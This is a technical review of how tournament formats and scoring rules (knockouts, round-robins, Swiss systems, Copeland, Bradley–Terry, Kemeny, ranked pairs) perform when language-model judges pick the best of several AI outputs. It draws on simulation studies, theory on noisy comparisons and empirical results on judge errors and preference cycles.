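In *Three Prominent Tournament Formats*, Ryvkin and Ortmann (2006) study effectivity, which they call predictive power. In their model, a player's performance in each match is a fixed ability plus new random noise, and the better performance wins. The table gives the probability that the best player wins when noise and ability vary by the same amount. Abilities follow either a normal distribution or a Pareto distribution, which produces a few players far better than the rest.

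| Players | Knockout, normal | Round-robin, normal | Knockout, Pareto | Round-robin, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 128 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Adding players creates more chances for an upset, but it may also widen the gap between the best player and the next. When abilities follow a Pareto distribution, the gap eventually matters more, so the knockout's success rate falls and then rises. A round-robin shows the same pattern even when abilities are normally distributed, because the best player can lose some matches and still finish first while its rivals take points from each other. When abilities are spread evenly over a fixed range, adding players only brings the top ones closer together, and the success rate at 128 players is 0.08 for a knockout and 0.19 for a round-robin.

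Whether generating more outputs makes the best one harder to find depends on how quality is distributed. The table doesn't compare formats using the same number of verdicts. With 128 players, the round-robin takes 8,128 matches and the knockout 127, so giving the knockout as many verdicts as the round-robin would allow 64 in every match.

Ryvkin and Ortmann also simulate a "contest", in which everyone performs once and the best performance wins. This resembles scoring each output once. With eight players and normally distributed abilities, the contest finds the best player with probability 0.46, slightly less often than a knockout.

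Appleton's *May the best man win* (1995) simulated fields of 8 and 16 players and measured how often the best player won. When few games were possible, a strong choice was a seeded "draw and process", which is two knockouts with different draws, plus a play-off if they produce different winners. When the players were closely matched and more games were possible, a double round-robin did best. Appleton found the Swiss system rather weak.

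Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2022), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the Swiss system, mainly because they also measure the whole ranking. They simulated each format a million times with 32 players under each of six sets of win probabilities, three artificial and three based on Elo ratings from chess, soccer and tennis. One of their measures is the number of inversions, pairs in which the weaker player finishes above the stronger.

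A five-round Swiss tournament, which takes 80 matches, produced fewer inversions than an 80-match knockout in 56% of simulations with the chess ratings and 94% of those with the most unequal artificial probabilities. With equal numbers of matches, the Swiss system also recovered the ranking better than formats that start with groups.

The Swiss system and the knockout were about equally good at finding a strong winner. But a knockout of 32 players needs only 31 matches to find its winner, and the other 49 in the simulation rank players who have already lost. A developer who needs only the winner could therefore use a knockout and get a similar result with less than half the matches. *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* (2009) likewise found a repeated knockout most efficient when only the top places matter.

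Sziklai and colleagues conclude that comparing the same pair several times is wasteful. Playing three games in every knockout match took 240 games and reduced inversions by less than 8% under every set of probabilities. Draw and process did better with 160 games. This is good evidence against repetition when the aim is a full ranking, but weaker evidence when the aim is to find the best of a few candidates, since three games per match raise the success rate from 0.42 to 0.60 in the eight-candidate calculation. Appleton also found a large improvement with eight players, though Sziklai and colleagues found a smaller one with 32.

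The study also found that seeding improved its measures by up to 10% when the organiser knew the true ranking, but by at most 3% when the seeds came from ratings with realistic errors. Seeding will probably help little when a developer has only a rough score for each output.

Adding matches can make the best candidate less likely to win. Devriesere and colleagues describe a study by Lahvička of the Czech ice hockey league, which holds play-offs after a double round-robin. The play-offs reduced the strongest team's average chance of becoming champion from 48% to 39%, because a short series replaced the results of a whole season. A developer who uses a round-robin to choose finalists and then ignores its results in the final could reduce the best candidate's chance in the same way.

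Devriesere and colleagues point out that almost every study uses a different model of win probabilities, so it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the format or from the model. Sziklai and colleagues use probabilities that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles, so they didn't test how well the Swiss system works with a cyclic judge.

### How many verdicts are enough if errors are independent?

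*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) assumes that every comparison is correct with probability at least p, where p is a constant above one half. It also assumes that errors are independent, even when the same pair is compared again.

Feige and colleagues prove that a total number of verdicts proportional to N log(1/Q) is enough to find the best of N candidates with an acceptable failure rate of Q. The number of verdicts per candidate therefore doesn't depend on the size of the field. It does grow with the field if a knockout simply repeats every match until an error anywhere is unlikely, because each match then takes a number of verdicts proportional to log(N/Q). Sorting the whole field takes a total proportional to N log(N/Q), so finding the winner takes fewer verdicts than producing a full ranking.

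One of their methods uses fewer verdicts by repeating matches mainly in the later rounds, which have fewer matches. Each pair meets once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third, and so on. With N candidates, this takes less than 3N verdicts in total. To reduce the failure rate to Q, the organiser multiplies the number of verdicts in every round by an amount proportional to log(1/Q).

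With 1,024 candidates and a 0.75 chance of winning each verdict, the best candidate wins an ordinary knockout only 6% of the time. The increasing schedule raises this to about 45% and takes 3,049 verdicts in total.

### What changes when the judge repeats its errors?

Model judges vary from run to run, and taking the majority of repeated verdicts can remove that variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked judges the same questions many times. On average, it took 11 verdicts for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the same judge's majority over 50. This result shows how quickly a judge's verdict becomes stable, but not whether it is right.

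*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges with people on 23 pairs of systems for which human votes showed a clear preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human preference on 22 pairs with 25 verdicts per pair, fewer than people needed on eight of the pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 failed to match the human preference on eight pairs at any sample size tested, and GPT-6 Luna failed on 16. On those pairs, the judge either preferred the other system or was too close to indifferent. When the judge preferred the other system, more verdicts only make the disagreement clearer.

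Repeated verdicts from one judge also tend to be wrong together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted the accuracy of a majority vote from the accuracy of single verdicts. Predictions that assumed independent errors were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one dataset and 9.3 on another. Allowing for correlation reduced these medians to 0.8 and 0.4.

Using different judges helps less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.206 between ten open-weight judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

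n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges, which comes to 3.5 here. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than five.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a decision model, a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge, had made with high confidence. Three language models made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One explanation in the paper is that the criterion's wording clearly favored a different answer from the human label. If so, some of these cases are disagreements about the criterion, and collecting more verdicts can't resolve them.

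Correlated errors can reverse which format performs better. Suppose the judge prefers the best of eight candidates in 75% of its pairings and always gives the same verdict on a given pair. Repeating matches then leaves the knockout's success rate at 42%. The round-robin still succeeds 54% of the time if matches between the other candidates are even, because it needs only one verdict per pair.

In an intermediate case, the judge's accuracy varies from pair to pair according to a beta distribution, the correction that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses. With an average accuracy of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.2 between repeated verdicts, the knockout succeeds 51% of the time with 21 verdicts and 54% with 27, the same as the round-robin. At higher correlations, the round-robin is the better use of the budget. The ten different judges above had a correlation of about 0.2, and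 repeated calls to a single judge may well be more correlated.

Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, study errors that repetition can't fix. The judge answers once for each pair and is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, for some constant γ > 0. Errors on different pairs are independent. Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. With high probability, this order puts every candidate within a constant multiple of log n places of its true position, where n is the number of candidates.

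Roughly, a candidate can end up m places too high only if it wins about half of its comparisons with the m better candidates it has passed. Since the judge is right more than half the time, the probability of this shrinks exponentially as m grows. Large mistakes are therefore very unlikely, but small ones still occur.

If the error rate is the same for every pair, the best and second-best candidates are equally likely to beat any third candidate, so only their direct comparison shows which is better. If the judge is right on 75% of pairs, then no method can find the best candidate more than 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons with other candidates also help, because the best candidate beats them more often than the second best does.

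These results still assume that errors on different pairs are independent. A judge that favours long answers breaks this assumption. A long but poor answer would win most of its matches, so it would score well in a round-robin and advance in a knockout. Changing the format can't correct this bias.

### A scaling law for knockouts

Best-of-n selection is easier when several outputs are correct and any of them will do. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyse this case. A model generates N solutions, and a knockout with a random draw compares each pair K times and takes the majority. They make two assumptions about the problem:

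- Each solution is correct with probability at least p_gen, which is above zero.
- For every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, each comparison independently favours the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which is above one half.

They then prove that

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ e^(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The term (1 − p_gen)^N is an upper bound on the chance that the model generates no correct solution. The rest of the bound covers the chance that the majority verdict is wrong in at least one match on a correct solution's path through the bracket. That path has at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ matches.

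Suppose the model is right 20% of the time and generates 16 solutions. The chance that none is correct is 2.8%. The formula guarantees a total failure rate below 5% with at least 42 comparisons per match if p_comp is 0.75, or at least 1,042 if it is 0.55.

Chen and colleagues also prove that adding solutions is enough, even with one comparison per match. If a fraction p of the solutions in a round are correct, and a correct solution beats an incorrect one with probability q, the fraction in the next round is

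p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This is larger than p whenever q is above one half and p is between 0 and 1. If 20% of the solutions are correct at the start and q = 0.75, the winner is correct 62% of the time with 16 solutions, 84% with 64 and 99% with 1,024. With the same q, a single best candidate would win a knockout of 1,024 only 6% of the time. The results differ because the number of correct solutions grows with the field, so losing one matters less.

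If the judge consistently prefers incorrect solutions, extra computation makes the result worse. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, but each comparison between a correct and an incorrect solution favours the correct one with probability 0.45. If each match is decided by enough repeated comparisons, the incorrect solution almost always wins. A knockout of 16 then returns a correct answer only if all 16 solutions are correct, which happens 2.8% of the time.

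A judge with high average accuracy can still violate the assumption, which must hold for every pair. A judge that is right on 75% of comparisons might always be right on some pairs and always wrong on others. If the pairs it gets wrong are scattered at random, generating more solutions still helps, because a knockout never pairs the same two solutions twice. If the errors all favour one kind of persuasive wrong answer, those answers survive and fill the later rounds. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy levelled off at about 80% even on problems where the judge seemed to meet the assumption.

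A cycle that contains both correct and incorrect solutions also breaks the assumption, because somewhere in it an incorrect solution must beat a correct one. Cycles among only correct or only incorrect solutions are harmless.

The four-candidate example violates the assumption no matter which candidate is the only correct solution. If C is the correct one, adding verdicts to each match makes a random knockout less likely to find it, because repetition removes the advantage C gets from beating A by a large margin.

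Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, which picks the solution with the highest average win rate. It requires some correct solutions to have an average win rate at least Δ higher than any incorrect one, for some Δ > 0. The judge can still consistently choose the wrong solution in some pairings. In the example, the league favours C, the Borda winner, so it works if C is the correct solution but not if A is.

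Neither format's assumptions are strictly weaker than the other's. If the only correct solution is a Condorcet winner, it meets the knockout's condition but, as with Borda scoring, may not have the highest average. The league's guarantee also requires a very large field. With Δ = 0.2, the formula guarantees 95% success only with about 2,500 solutions, each compared with about as many randomly drawn opponents, and it gives no guarantee for a field of 16.

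## What happens when tournament formats are tested on AI outputs?

Few studies have compared tournament formats directly on AI outputs, and their results vary widely. A round-robin beat a knockout by 0.4 percentage points in one experiment, by 0.1 to 0.3 in another and by 5.7 in a third. In a fourth, the knockout was ahead by about ten points. The gap seems to depend on how many of the candidates are good and on what counts as a separate candidate. In studies that also changed the judge or the question it was asked, those changes usually affected the results more than the format did.

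### Ranking plans to train an agent

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tournaments to reward an agent during training. The agent, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, planned trips with tools such as map search and train timetables. It wrote eight plans for each request, and Qwen3-Max compared them in pairs as the judge. The judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as the final plans, then scored both plans. It saw each pair in both orders, and the plan with the higher total score won.

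This kind of training uses the whole ranking. With N plans, the best gets a reward of 1, and the reward falls by 1/(N − 1) with each place, down to 0 for the worst. Training then makes plans with above-average rewards more likely, so the format affects which behaviour is strengthened. If the candidates in the four-candidate example were the plans, ranking by number of wins would reward A and B most, whereas comparing everything with A would reward C most.

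Zhang and colleagues trained the agent with each of five tournament formats. The table shows how often two test judges preferred the agent's plans for 250 test requests to reference plans from stronger models.

| Format | How it ranks the eight plans | Comparisons | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | – | – | 16.4% |
| Fixed anchor | By scores against one plan, written with random sampling turned off | 7 | 27.8% |
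| Swiss | By wins over three rounds, then by opponents' wins | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | By how long each plan survives, with two losses allowed and a random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | By how long each plan survives, with seeds from the fixed anchor | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | By number of opponents beaten | 28 | 32.9% |

They conclude that the seeded knockout is almost as accurate as the round-robin and takes much less computation. But they give a single figure for each format, without error bars or repeated training runs. With 250 requests, a win rate of 30% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the difference between two formats could have a standard error of about 4 points. Using the same requests for every format and averaging over two judges and several criteria should reduce this somewhat. All five formats clearly improved the agent, but the 0.4-point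 gap between the top two is far too small to show which is better, and even the 5.1-point gap between the fixed anchor and the round-robin could be chance. Differences between training runs would add further uncertainty.

The ranking of the formats also varied by type of request. On requests to compare means of transport, the fixed anchor reached 30.9%, while the round-robin stayed below 24%. On searches for nearby places, the seeded knockout beat the round-robin by 69.9% to 66.3%. Such reversals are unsurprising, since each type had only 50 test requests.

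Zhang and colleagues blame double elimination's lower score on its random draw, which can make strong plans meet early. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two elimination formats differ in both the seeding and the number of losses allowed. To separate these effects, the experiment would also need to test a randomly drawn knockout or a seeded double elimination.

The trained agent's win rate measures ranking accuracy only indirectly, because training averages over many groups of plans. This averaging partly cancels random errors in the rankings, but not errors that always favour the same kind of plan. A more direct test would apply all five formats to the same groups and check how closely the rankings agree.

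Generating more plans had a larger effect than changing the format. The seeded knockout's win rate rose from 32.5% to 41.8% when it had 16 plans per request instead of eight. The larger knockout takes 30 comparisons, two more than a round-robin of eight. If most of the budget goes to the judge's calls, a larger knockout looks like a better use of it than a complete round-robin. However, the agent has to write twice as many plans, and each may involve many tool calls.

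### Choosing one answer from eight

Guan and Du compared tournament formats for best-of-n selection. GPT-5.2 wrote eight answers to each of 300 chess problems. Each problem listed the moves of a game but left out the destination square of the last move, and any legal square counted as correct. In each match, GPT-5 mini compared two answers on five criteria, such as logic and factual accuracy, and the answer that won a majority of the criteria won the match. GPT-5 mini judged each criterion twice, once with the answers in each order, and a coin toss decided the criterion if the two judgments disagreed.

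| Method | Matches per problem | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One answer chosen at random | 0 | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70.0% |
| Swiss | 12 | 70.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 or 15 | 72.3% |
| Copeland score after a round-robin | 28 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | – | 80.0% |

In their view, the knockout "captures most of the signal" in the full set of verdicts. It gains 12.7 points over picking at random, while Copeland gains 18.3, so the knockout gets 69% of the improvement with a quarter of the matches. But a developer who already runs the knockout will care more about what switching to Copeland would add. The knockout selected a correct answer on 210 problems and Copeland on 227, while 240 problems had at least one correct answer among the eight. Copeland recovered 17 of the 30 problems that the knockout got wrong but could have got right.

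This lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Copeland missed only 13 of the 240 solvable problems, so the knockout alone was right on at most 13. If it was right on all 13, Copeland alone was right on 30. Even this split, the least favourable to Copeland, gives a p-value below 0.02.

Whether the round-robin's extra accuracy is worth the extra calls to the judge depends on the task. Each match takes ten calls, so the round-robin needs 210 more per problem than the knockout, or about 3,700 for each additional correct answer. The knockout needs about 550 calls for each correct answer it adds over random choice.

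If both formats used the same verdicts, Copeland's lead also gives a lower limit on how often cycles affected the choice. The two formats can pick different answers only when there is no Condorcet winner, and both then pick from the top cycle if no match is tied. So the top cycle must have contained both correct and incorrect answers on at least 17 problems, or 7% of those with a correct answer to find. Guan and Du don't say whether the knockout reused the round-robin's verdicts. If it didn't, some of the differences may come from verdicts that changed between runs.

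They also measured transitivity, but only for each criterion separately. Depending on the criterion and the judge, 89% to 98% of triples were transitive, compared with 75% for a judge that flips a coin and never declares a tie. These figures are hard to connect to the 17 problems because a majority across five criteria decided each match, and a majority can produce more cycles than the individual criteria do, as in Condorcet's paradox, or fewer. The verifiers could also express no preference, so the remaining 2% to 11% may include violations caused by ties.

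### When one correct answer has to survive

When a correct answer was paired with an incorrect one in the chess problems, the majority chose the correct one 87.9% of the time. Guan and Du argue that, at this accuracy, a knockout is unlikely to eliminate the correct answer regardless of the bracket. This is true when several answers are correct, which was usually the case here because 57% of all answers were correct.

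This is less true when only one of the eight answers is correct. If errors are independent, the correct answer has a 68% chance of winning a knockout, by the earlier calculation for a single best candidate. It has about an 82% chance of winning a round-robin if the incorrect answers are evenly matched with each other. Copeland's advantage should therefore be larger on problems where correct answers are rare.

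Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, would be a good place to check this, but Guan and Du compared formats only on the two chess tasks. With 16 answers per question from GPT-5.2, the knockout selected a correct answer on 15.3% of the exam questions. It eliminated every correct answer on another 12.7%, which is 45% of the questions that had at least one. The judge's accuracy in matches between correct and incorrect answers was also lower, at 78.4%.

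The researchers tested how the bracket affected results on all five tasks by drawing five random brackets for each problem. The table shows the lowest and highest result on each task.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, 150 competition maths problems | 80.7–84.0% | 97.3–99.3% |
| HMMT, 93 harder maths problems | 36.6–40.9% | 53.8–58.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 300 questions | 14.3–16.0% | 49.0–50.3% |
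| Legal chess moves, 300 problems | 68.7–71.3% | 98.0–99.0% |
| Best chess move, 300 positions | 1.98–2.10 pawns | 0.13–0.21 pawns |

This variation isn't small compared with the differences between elimination formats and the Swiss system, though Guan and Du describe it as small compared with the differences between their method and the alternatives. On legal moves, the best and worst brackets for GPT-5.2 are 2.7 points apart, while double elimination leads the original knockout by 2.3 points. Copeland scores 75.7%, well above all five brackets.

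The order of the formats was also unstable when the task was to choose the best chess move. A chess engine scored the position after each chosen move, in pawns. With GPT-5.2's answers, the knockout scored 1.98, the Swiss system 1.94 and double elimination 1.91. With Gemini's answers, the order was reversed: double elimination scored 0.19, and the Swiss system was slightly ahead of the knockout, though both round to 0.17. For GPT-5.2, the knockout's lead over a method without tournaments was 0.13 pawns, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.24. Given that much uncertainty, differences of a few hundredths of a pawn are weak evidence that any format is better.

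### Several scoring rules, one set of verdicts

In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) applied Copeland, Bradley–Terry and Elo to the same verdicts. GPT-OSS-20B judged solutions written by up to 58 models for 120 problems from four maths competitions. For all three ranking rules, they treated each distinct final answer as one candidate, however many solutions reached it. In the main test, they compared only the four most common answers to each problem, the same number of candidates as in the running example.

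They also ran a knockout between solutions with different answers. In a second test, on the 30 AIME problems from 2025, they used solutions from only the weakest 3 to 30 models and compared all the answers. The first results column below averages the four competitions, each with three sample sizes.

| Method | Four competitions | 3 weakest models | 15 weakest models | 30 weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
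| One solution at random | 75.4% | 11.2% | 34.3% | 52.1% |
| Most common answer | 94.8% | 19.6% | 54.7% | 83.3% |
| Knockout | 95.1% | 9.3% | 57.9% | 83.6% |
| Copeland | 85.0% | 26.7% | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| Bradley–Terry | 86.2% | 27.0% | 76.3% | 60.7% |
| Elo | 80.7% | 24.3% | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| Borda plus separate scores | 96.9% | 27.0% | 74.0% | 91.7% |

The knockout beats Copeland by ten points in the first column, the opposite of the result on chess moves. This is probably because a common answer gets many entries in the knockout, so it can lose several matches and stay in. Copeland gives each distinct answer one entry, no matter how many models produced it, which discards strong evidence when most models are right. Picking the most common answer, without any judge, beats all three ranking rules in the first column.

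The results for weak models fit this explanation. Among solutions from the three weakest models, the correct answer was the most common one on only 7 of the 30 problems, and Copeland and Bradley–Terry did much better than the knockout. With the 30 weakest models, the correct answer was the most common one on 25 problems, and the knockout did much better than both. Copies of a candidate also changed the winner in the running example, but in these tests the copies carry information because different models reached the same answer separately.

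Borda with separate scores has the best results in the first and last columns. Its 31-point lead over Bradley–Terry in the last column must come mainly from the separate scores, because Borda and Bradley–Terry give the same ranking when every pair has equal weight, as shown earlier. The judge scores each solution on its own, and the method adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, so an answer gains when more solutions share it.

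Comparing Copeland with Bradley–Terry is the cleanest test of whether to count margins, because both use the same candidates and verdicts. Across the 12 settings of the main test and six groups of weak models, Bradley–Terry was more accurate in ten and Copeland in seven, with one tie. The largest difference was 7.1 points, for the 15 weakest models. These results support neither rule in general, but the rule alone can change which output wins on at least 7% of problems in some settings.

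Elo's poor results are weak evidence about Elo ratings as leaderboards use them. Yao and colleagues went through the comparisons once, in a shuffled order, with K = 400. At that setting, a single win between equally rated answers opens a gap of 400 points, which makes the winner a ten-to-one favourite over the loser. With updates this large, the order of the last few comparisons can easily decide the result.

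*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) found almost no difference between a knockout and an Elo rating based on a round-robin. Its judges, trained to reason before each verdict, chose among eight solutions to each problem from MATH, a collection of competition math problems.

| | 7B judge, one verdict | 7B judge, majority of eight | 32B judge, one verdict | 32B judge, majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
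| Knockout | 88.2% | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| Elo | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.3% | 90.5% |

Elo is ahead in all four columns, but the columns aren't independent tests because they use the same problems. The paper describes Elo as consistently better and the knockout as only slightly worse with far fewer comparisons, and the second point matters more in practice. Using eight verdicts per match raised the knockout's score by 0.4 to 0.5 points, more than Elo's lead over the single-verdict knockout. But this takes 56 verdicts, compared with 28 for a single round-robin.

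Rankings of AI agents can also agree across very different rules. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) ranked agents that 25 teams had entered in a contest of simulated negotiations and other social problems. They used Elo, Copeland, and two voting rules that still give a ranking when majorities form a cycle. The same three agents were strongest under all four methods. The rankings were based on scores in the simulations, so they don't test an AI judge's cycles. The top agents may also have been easy to separate from the rest, since only five entries did significantly better than a simple baseline agent.

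### The effect of changing the judge

Three of these studies changed the judge, or the question given to it, as well as the format. The table shows how much each change affected accuracy, in percentage points.

| Study | Change of format or scoring rule | Change of judge or question |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, MATH | Knockout to Elo: +0.1 to +0.3 | 7B judge to 32B judge: +1.7 to +1.8 |
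| Guan and Du, legal chess moves by GPT-5.2 | Knockout to Copeland: +5.7 | One general question to five criteria: +8.3 |
| Yao and colleagues, AIME | Copeland to Bradley–Terry: −3.0 to +7.1 | DeepSeek-R1 8B to GPT-OSS-20B: +2.1 to +6.4 |

The second row compares two versions of the knockout that use the same judge model and number of calls. In one, the judge answered five times which solution was better overall, and in the other, it compared the solutions once on each of five criteria. Across both generators and the four tasks with right and wrong answers, the criteria raised accuracy by 2.0 to 13.3 points. Asking the general question five times instead of once raised it by only 0.7 to 3.2 points. This fits the earlier evidence that repeated verdicts from one judge tend to share errors.

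In the third row, the scoring rule and the judge have effects of similar size. But the two columns come from different sets of solutions, and the judge's effect was measured for a method that combines pairwise verdicts with separate scores. Treating each distinct answer as one candidate, instead of letting every solution compete, had a larger effect than either the scoring rule or the judge.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, discussed earlier, isolates the judge's effect from the format's, because every format produces the same winner when there are only two candidates. Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-6 Luna as the judge would lose the human-preferred result on at least 15 of the paper's 23 pairs, and no format could recover it from Luna's verdicts.

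Whether a knockout helps can also depend on the judge. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) compared scoring each output separately with averaging the scores it received in a knockout. It used three Llama models as judges and measured how well each method's scores correlated with human scores. The table gives the results with each pair judged in both orders.

| | 1B judge | 3B judge | 70B judge |
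|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answers, scored separately | 0.400 | 0.365 | 0.615 |
| Exam answers, knockout | 0.443 | 0.558 | 0.648 |
| Translations, scored separately | 0.050 | 0.187 | 0.397 |
| Translations, knockout | 0.087 | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The knockout helped every judge on exam answers but made the largest judge much worse on translations. It raised the correlation by 0.07 on average across all the tests. Replacing the 3B judge with the 70B one raised the correlation by 0.25 when exam answers were scored separately. Sandan and colleagues suggest that comparisons help most when the task is hard for the judge, and that seeing other translations may have distracted a judge that could already score each one well on its own.

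They also argue that extra rounds improve the scores of exam answers. Scores for answers that survived the first round had a correlation of 0.56 with human scores, compared with 0.48 for answers eliminated in that round. But the survivors are different answers, usually better ones, so the difference may come from selection rather than the extra comparisons. For translations, the correlation was lower for survivors (0.15) than for those eliminated in the first round (0.23). Scoring the same answers after one comparison and again after several would separate the two explanations. The study didn't include a round-robin, so that test still wouldn't show how a knockout compares with one.

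### How often do formats disagree?

Comparing two formats' average accuracy gives only a lower limit on how often they choose different outputs. In the chess problems, two brackets could each be right 70% of the time and differ on whether they were right on 20% of the problems, since 80% of the problems had a correct answer available. They could choose different answers even more often, because many problems had several correct ones. For open-ended tasks such as travel plans, two formats with the same average score could select different plans every time.

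Few studies count these disagreements or relate them to the rate of cycles. Guan and Du already have most of the data for such a count, because their round-robins produced 8,400 match results, 28 for each of the 300 chess problems. From these results, they could find every problem without a Condorcet winner and work out which output wins under each of the 315 possible brackets, without calling the judge again.

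## What can be done about a cycle once it is found?

A developer can try to prevent cycles by collecting verdicts differently, keep the verdicts and look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of them, or accept the cycle and choose among its members. The best option depends on whether the cycle is a mistake, and the developer often can't tell that from the verdicts alone.

### Preventing cycles

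Many violations of transitivity come from position bias and from rules about ties. A developer can prevent some of them by reducing the bias and changing the rules, without training a new judge.

The surest method is to have the judge score each output separately and compare the average scores, which can't form a cycle on a single prompt. Wang and colleagues calculate the average by weighting each possible score by the probability the judge gives it, instead of keeping only the most likely score. On RewardBench, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

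Scoring answers separately avoids cycles, but its effect on accuracy depends on the judge. GPT-4o reached 90.5% accuracy when it compared two answers directly, 2.5 points higher than with separate scores. All three smaller judges in the study were more accurate with separate scores than with any form of direct comparison.

*TrustJudge* keeps direct comparisons but changes how it combines the results from the two presentation orders. For each outcome (A wins, B wins or a tie), it adds the judge's probabilities from both orders, then picks the outcome with the highest total. Suppose the probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when A comes first, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 when B comes first. The usual method records a tie because the judge favors A in one order and B in the other. *TrustJudge* gets totals of 1.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so A wins.

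The table shows the share of five-output sets with at least one violation and the share of pairs where the verdict matched the reference.

| Judge | Violations, usual method | Violations, *TrustJudge* | Matches, usual method | Matches, *TrustJudge* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 17.8% | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 8.5% | 75.7% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
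| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

The gains in accuracy are hard to interpret because this measure counts every tie as wrong, so settling ties by coin toss would also raise it. If the smallest judge tied on 14% of pairs, coin tosses alone would add seven points. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that the probabilities help. They gave ties half a point, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy still rose from 58.9% to 68.6% when they used the probabilities instead of only the most likely verdict. In this test, the model compared two answers directly without reasoning first.

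Yu and colleagues tried to prevent cycles by training a judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on filtered verdicts from Qwen2.5-Max. Within each group of answers connected by cycles or ties, the filter ranked the answers by number of wins and dropped every verdict that disagreed with the ranking. About 80% of the verdicts remained.

Filtering reduced the share of answers in non-transitive components from 64.3% to 50.5%. Dropping a random 20% of the verdicts had no such effect, so the reduction depends on which verdicts the filter drops. But agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1% on about 650 questions, which could easily be chance, so filtering did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

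In the four-candidate example, for instance, the filter would use the majority verdicts to rank A and B equal first, with two wins each, and C and D equal last. It would then drop three of the six verdicts, including C's win over A, the only lopsided result in the table.

A developer with several judges can instead give less weight to the inconsistent ones. *Who can we trust?* adds a number σ_k for each judge k to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability of i beating j becomes

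1/(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

A judge whose probabilities barely follow the common ranking gets a large σ_k and so has less influence. Weighting judges this way instead of equally raised the average correlation with human scores from 49.4 to 50.5 for summaries and from 58.5 to 59.8 for dialogue replies, where 100 is perfect agreement. The method can't detect a bias that most of the judges share, such as favoring long answers, because those judges look consistent.

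### Finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions

Suppose a true ranking exists and each verdict is independently wrong with the same probability ε, which is below one half. Each verdict that a ranking contradicts multiplies that ranking's likelihood by ε/(1 − ε), which is less than one, so the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts has the highest likelihood. This is the best argument for repairing cycles. The method of choosing the ranking with the fewest contradictions is named after John Kemeny, who proposed it in 1959.

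A related method, the minimum feedback arc set, represents each majority as an arrow and reverses or removes as few arrows as possible to break every cycle. Its simplest version ignores the size of each majority. In the example, reversing C's win over A breaks every cycle and gives the ranking A, B, D, C. If each share comes from 100 verdicts, this ranking matches only 280 of the 600 verdicts.

Kemeny's method counts verdicts, so it keeps C above A and contradicts two narrow majorities. Three rankings do this, and each matches 350 verdicts: C, A, B, D; B, C, A, D; and B, D, C, A. The method rules out A and D as winners but doesn't determine which of B and C wins.

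Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard in general, but that rarely matters for best-of-n selection. Eight outputs have only 40,320 possible rankings, and a computer can check them all.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, is easier to follow by hand:

1. List the majorities from largest to smallest.
2. Accept the largest one.
3. Go down the list, accepting each majority unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted.
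4. Read off the ranking from the accepted majorities.

Five majorities in the example are the same size, so the method also needs a tie-break. The table takes them in alphabetical order.

| Majority | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C beats A | Accept | Largest majority |
| A beats B | Accept | No cycle |
| A beats D | Accept | No cycle |
| B beats C | Reject | C is already above A, and A above B |
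| B beats D | Accept | No cycle |
| D beats C | Reject | C is already above A, and A above D |

The result is C, A, B, D. With a different tie-break, B or D can win, but A can't, because the method always accepts C's win over A first.

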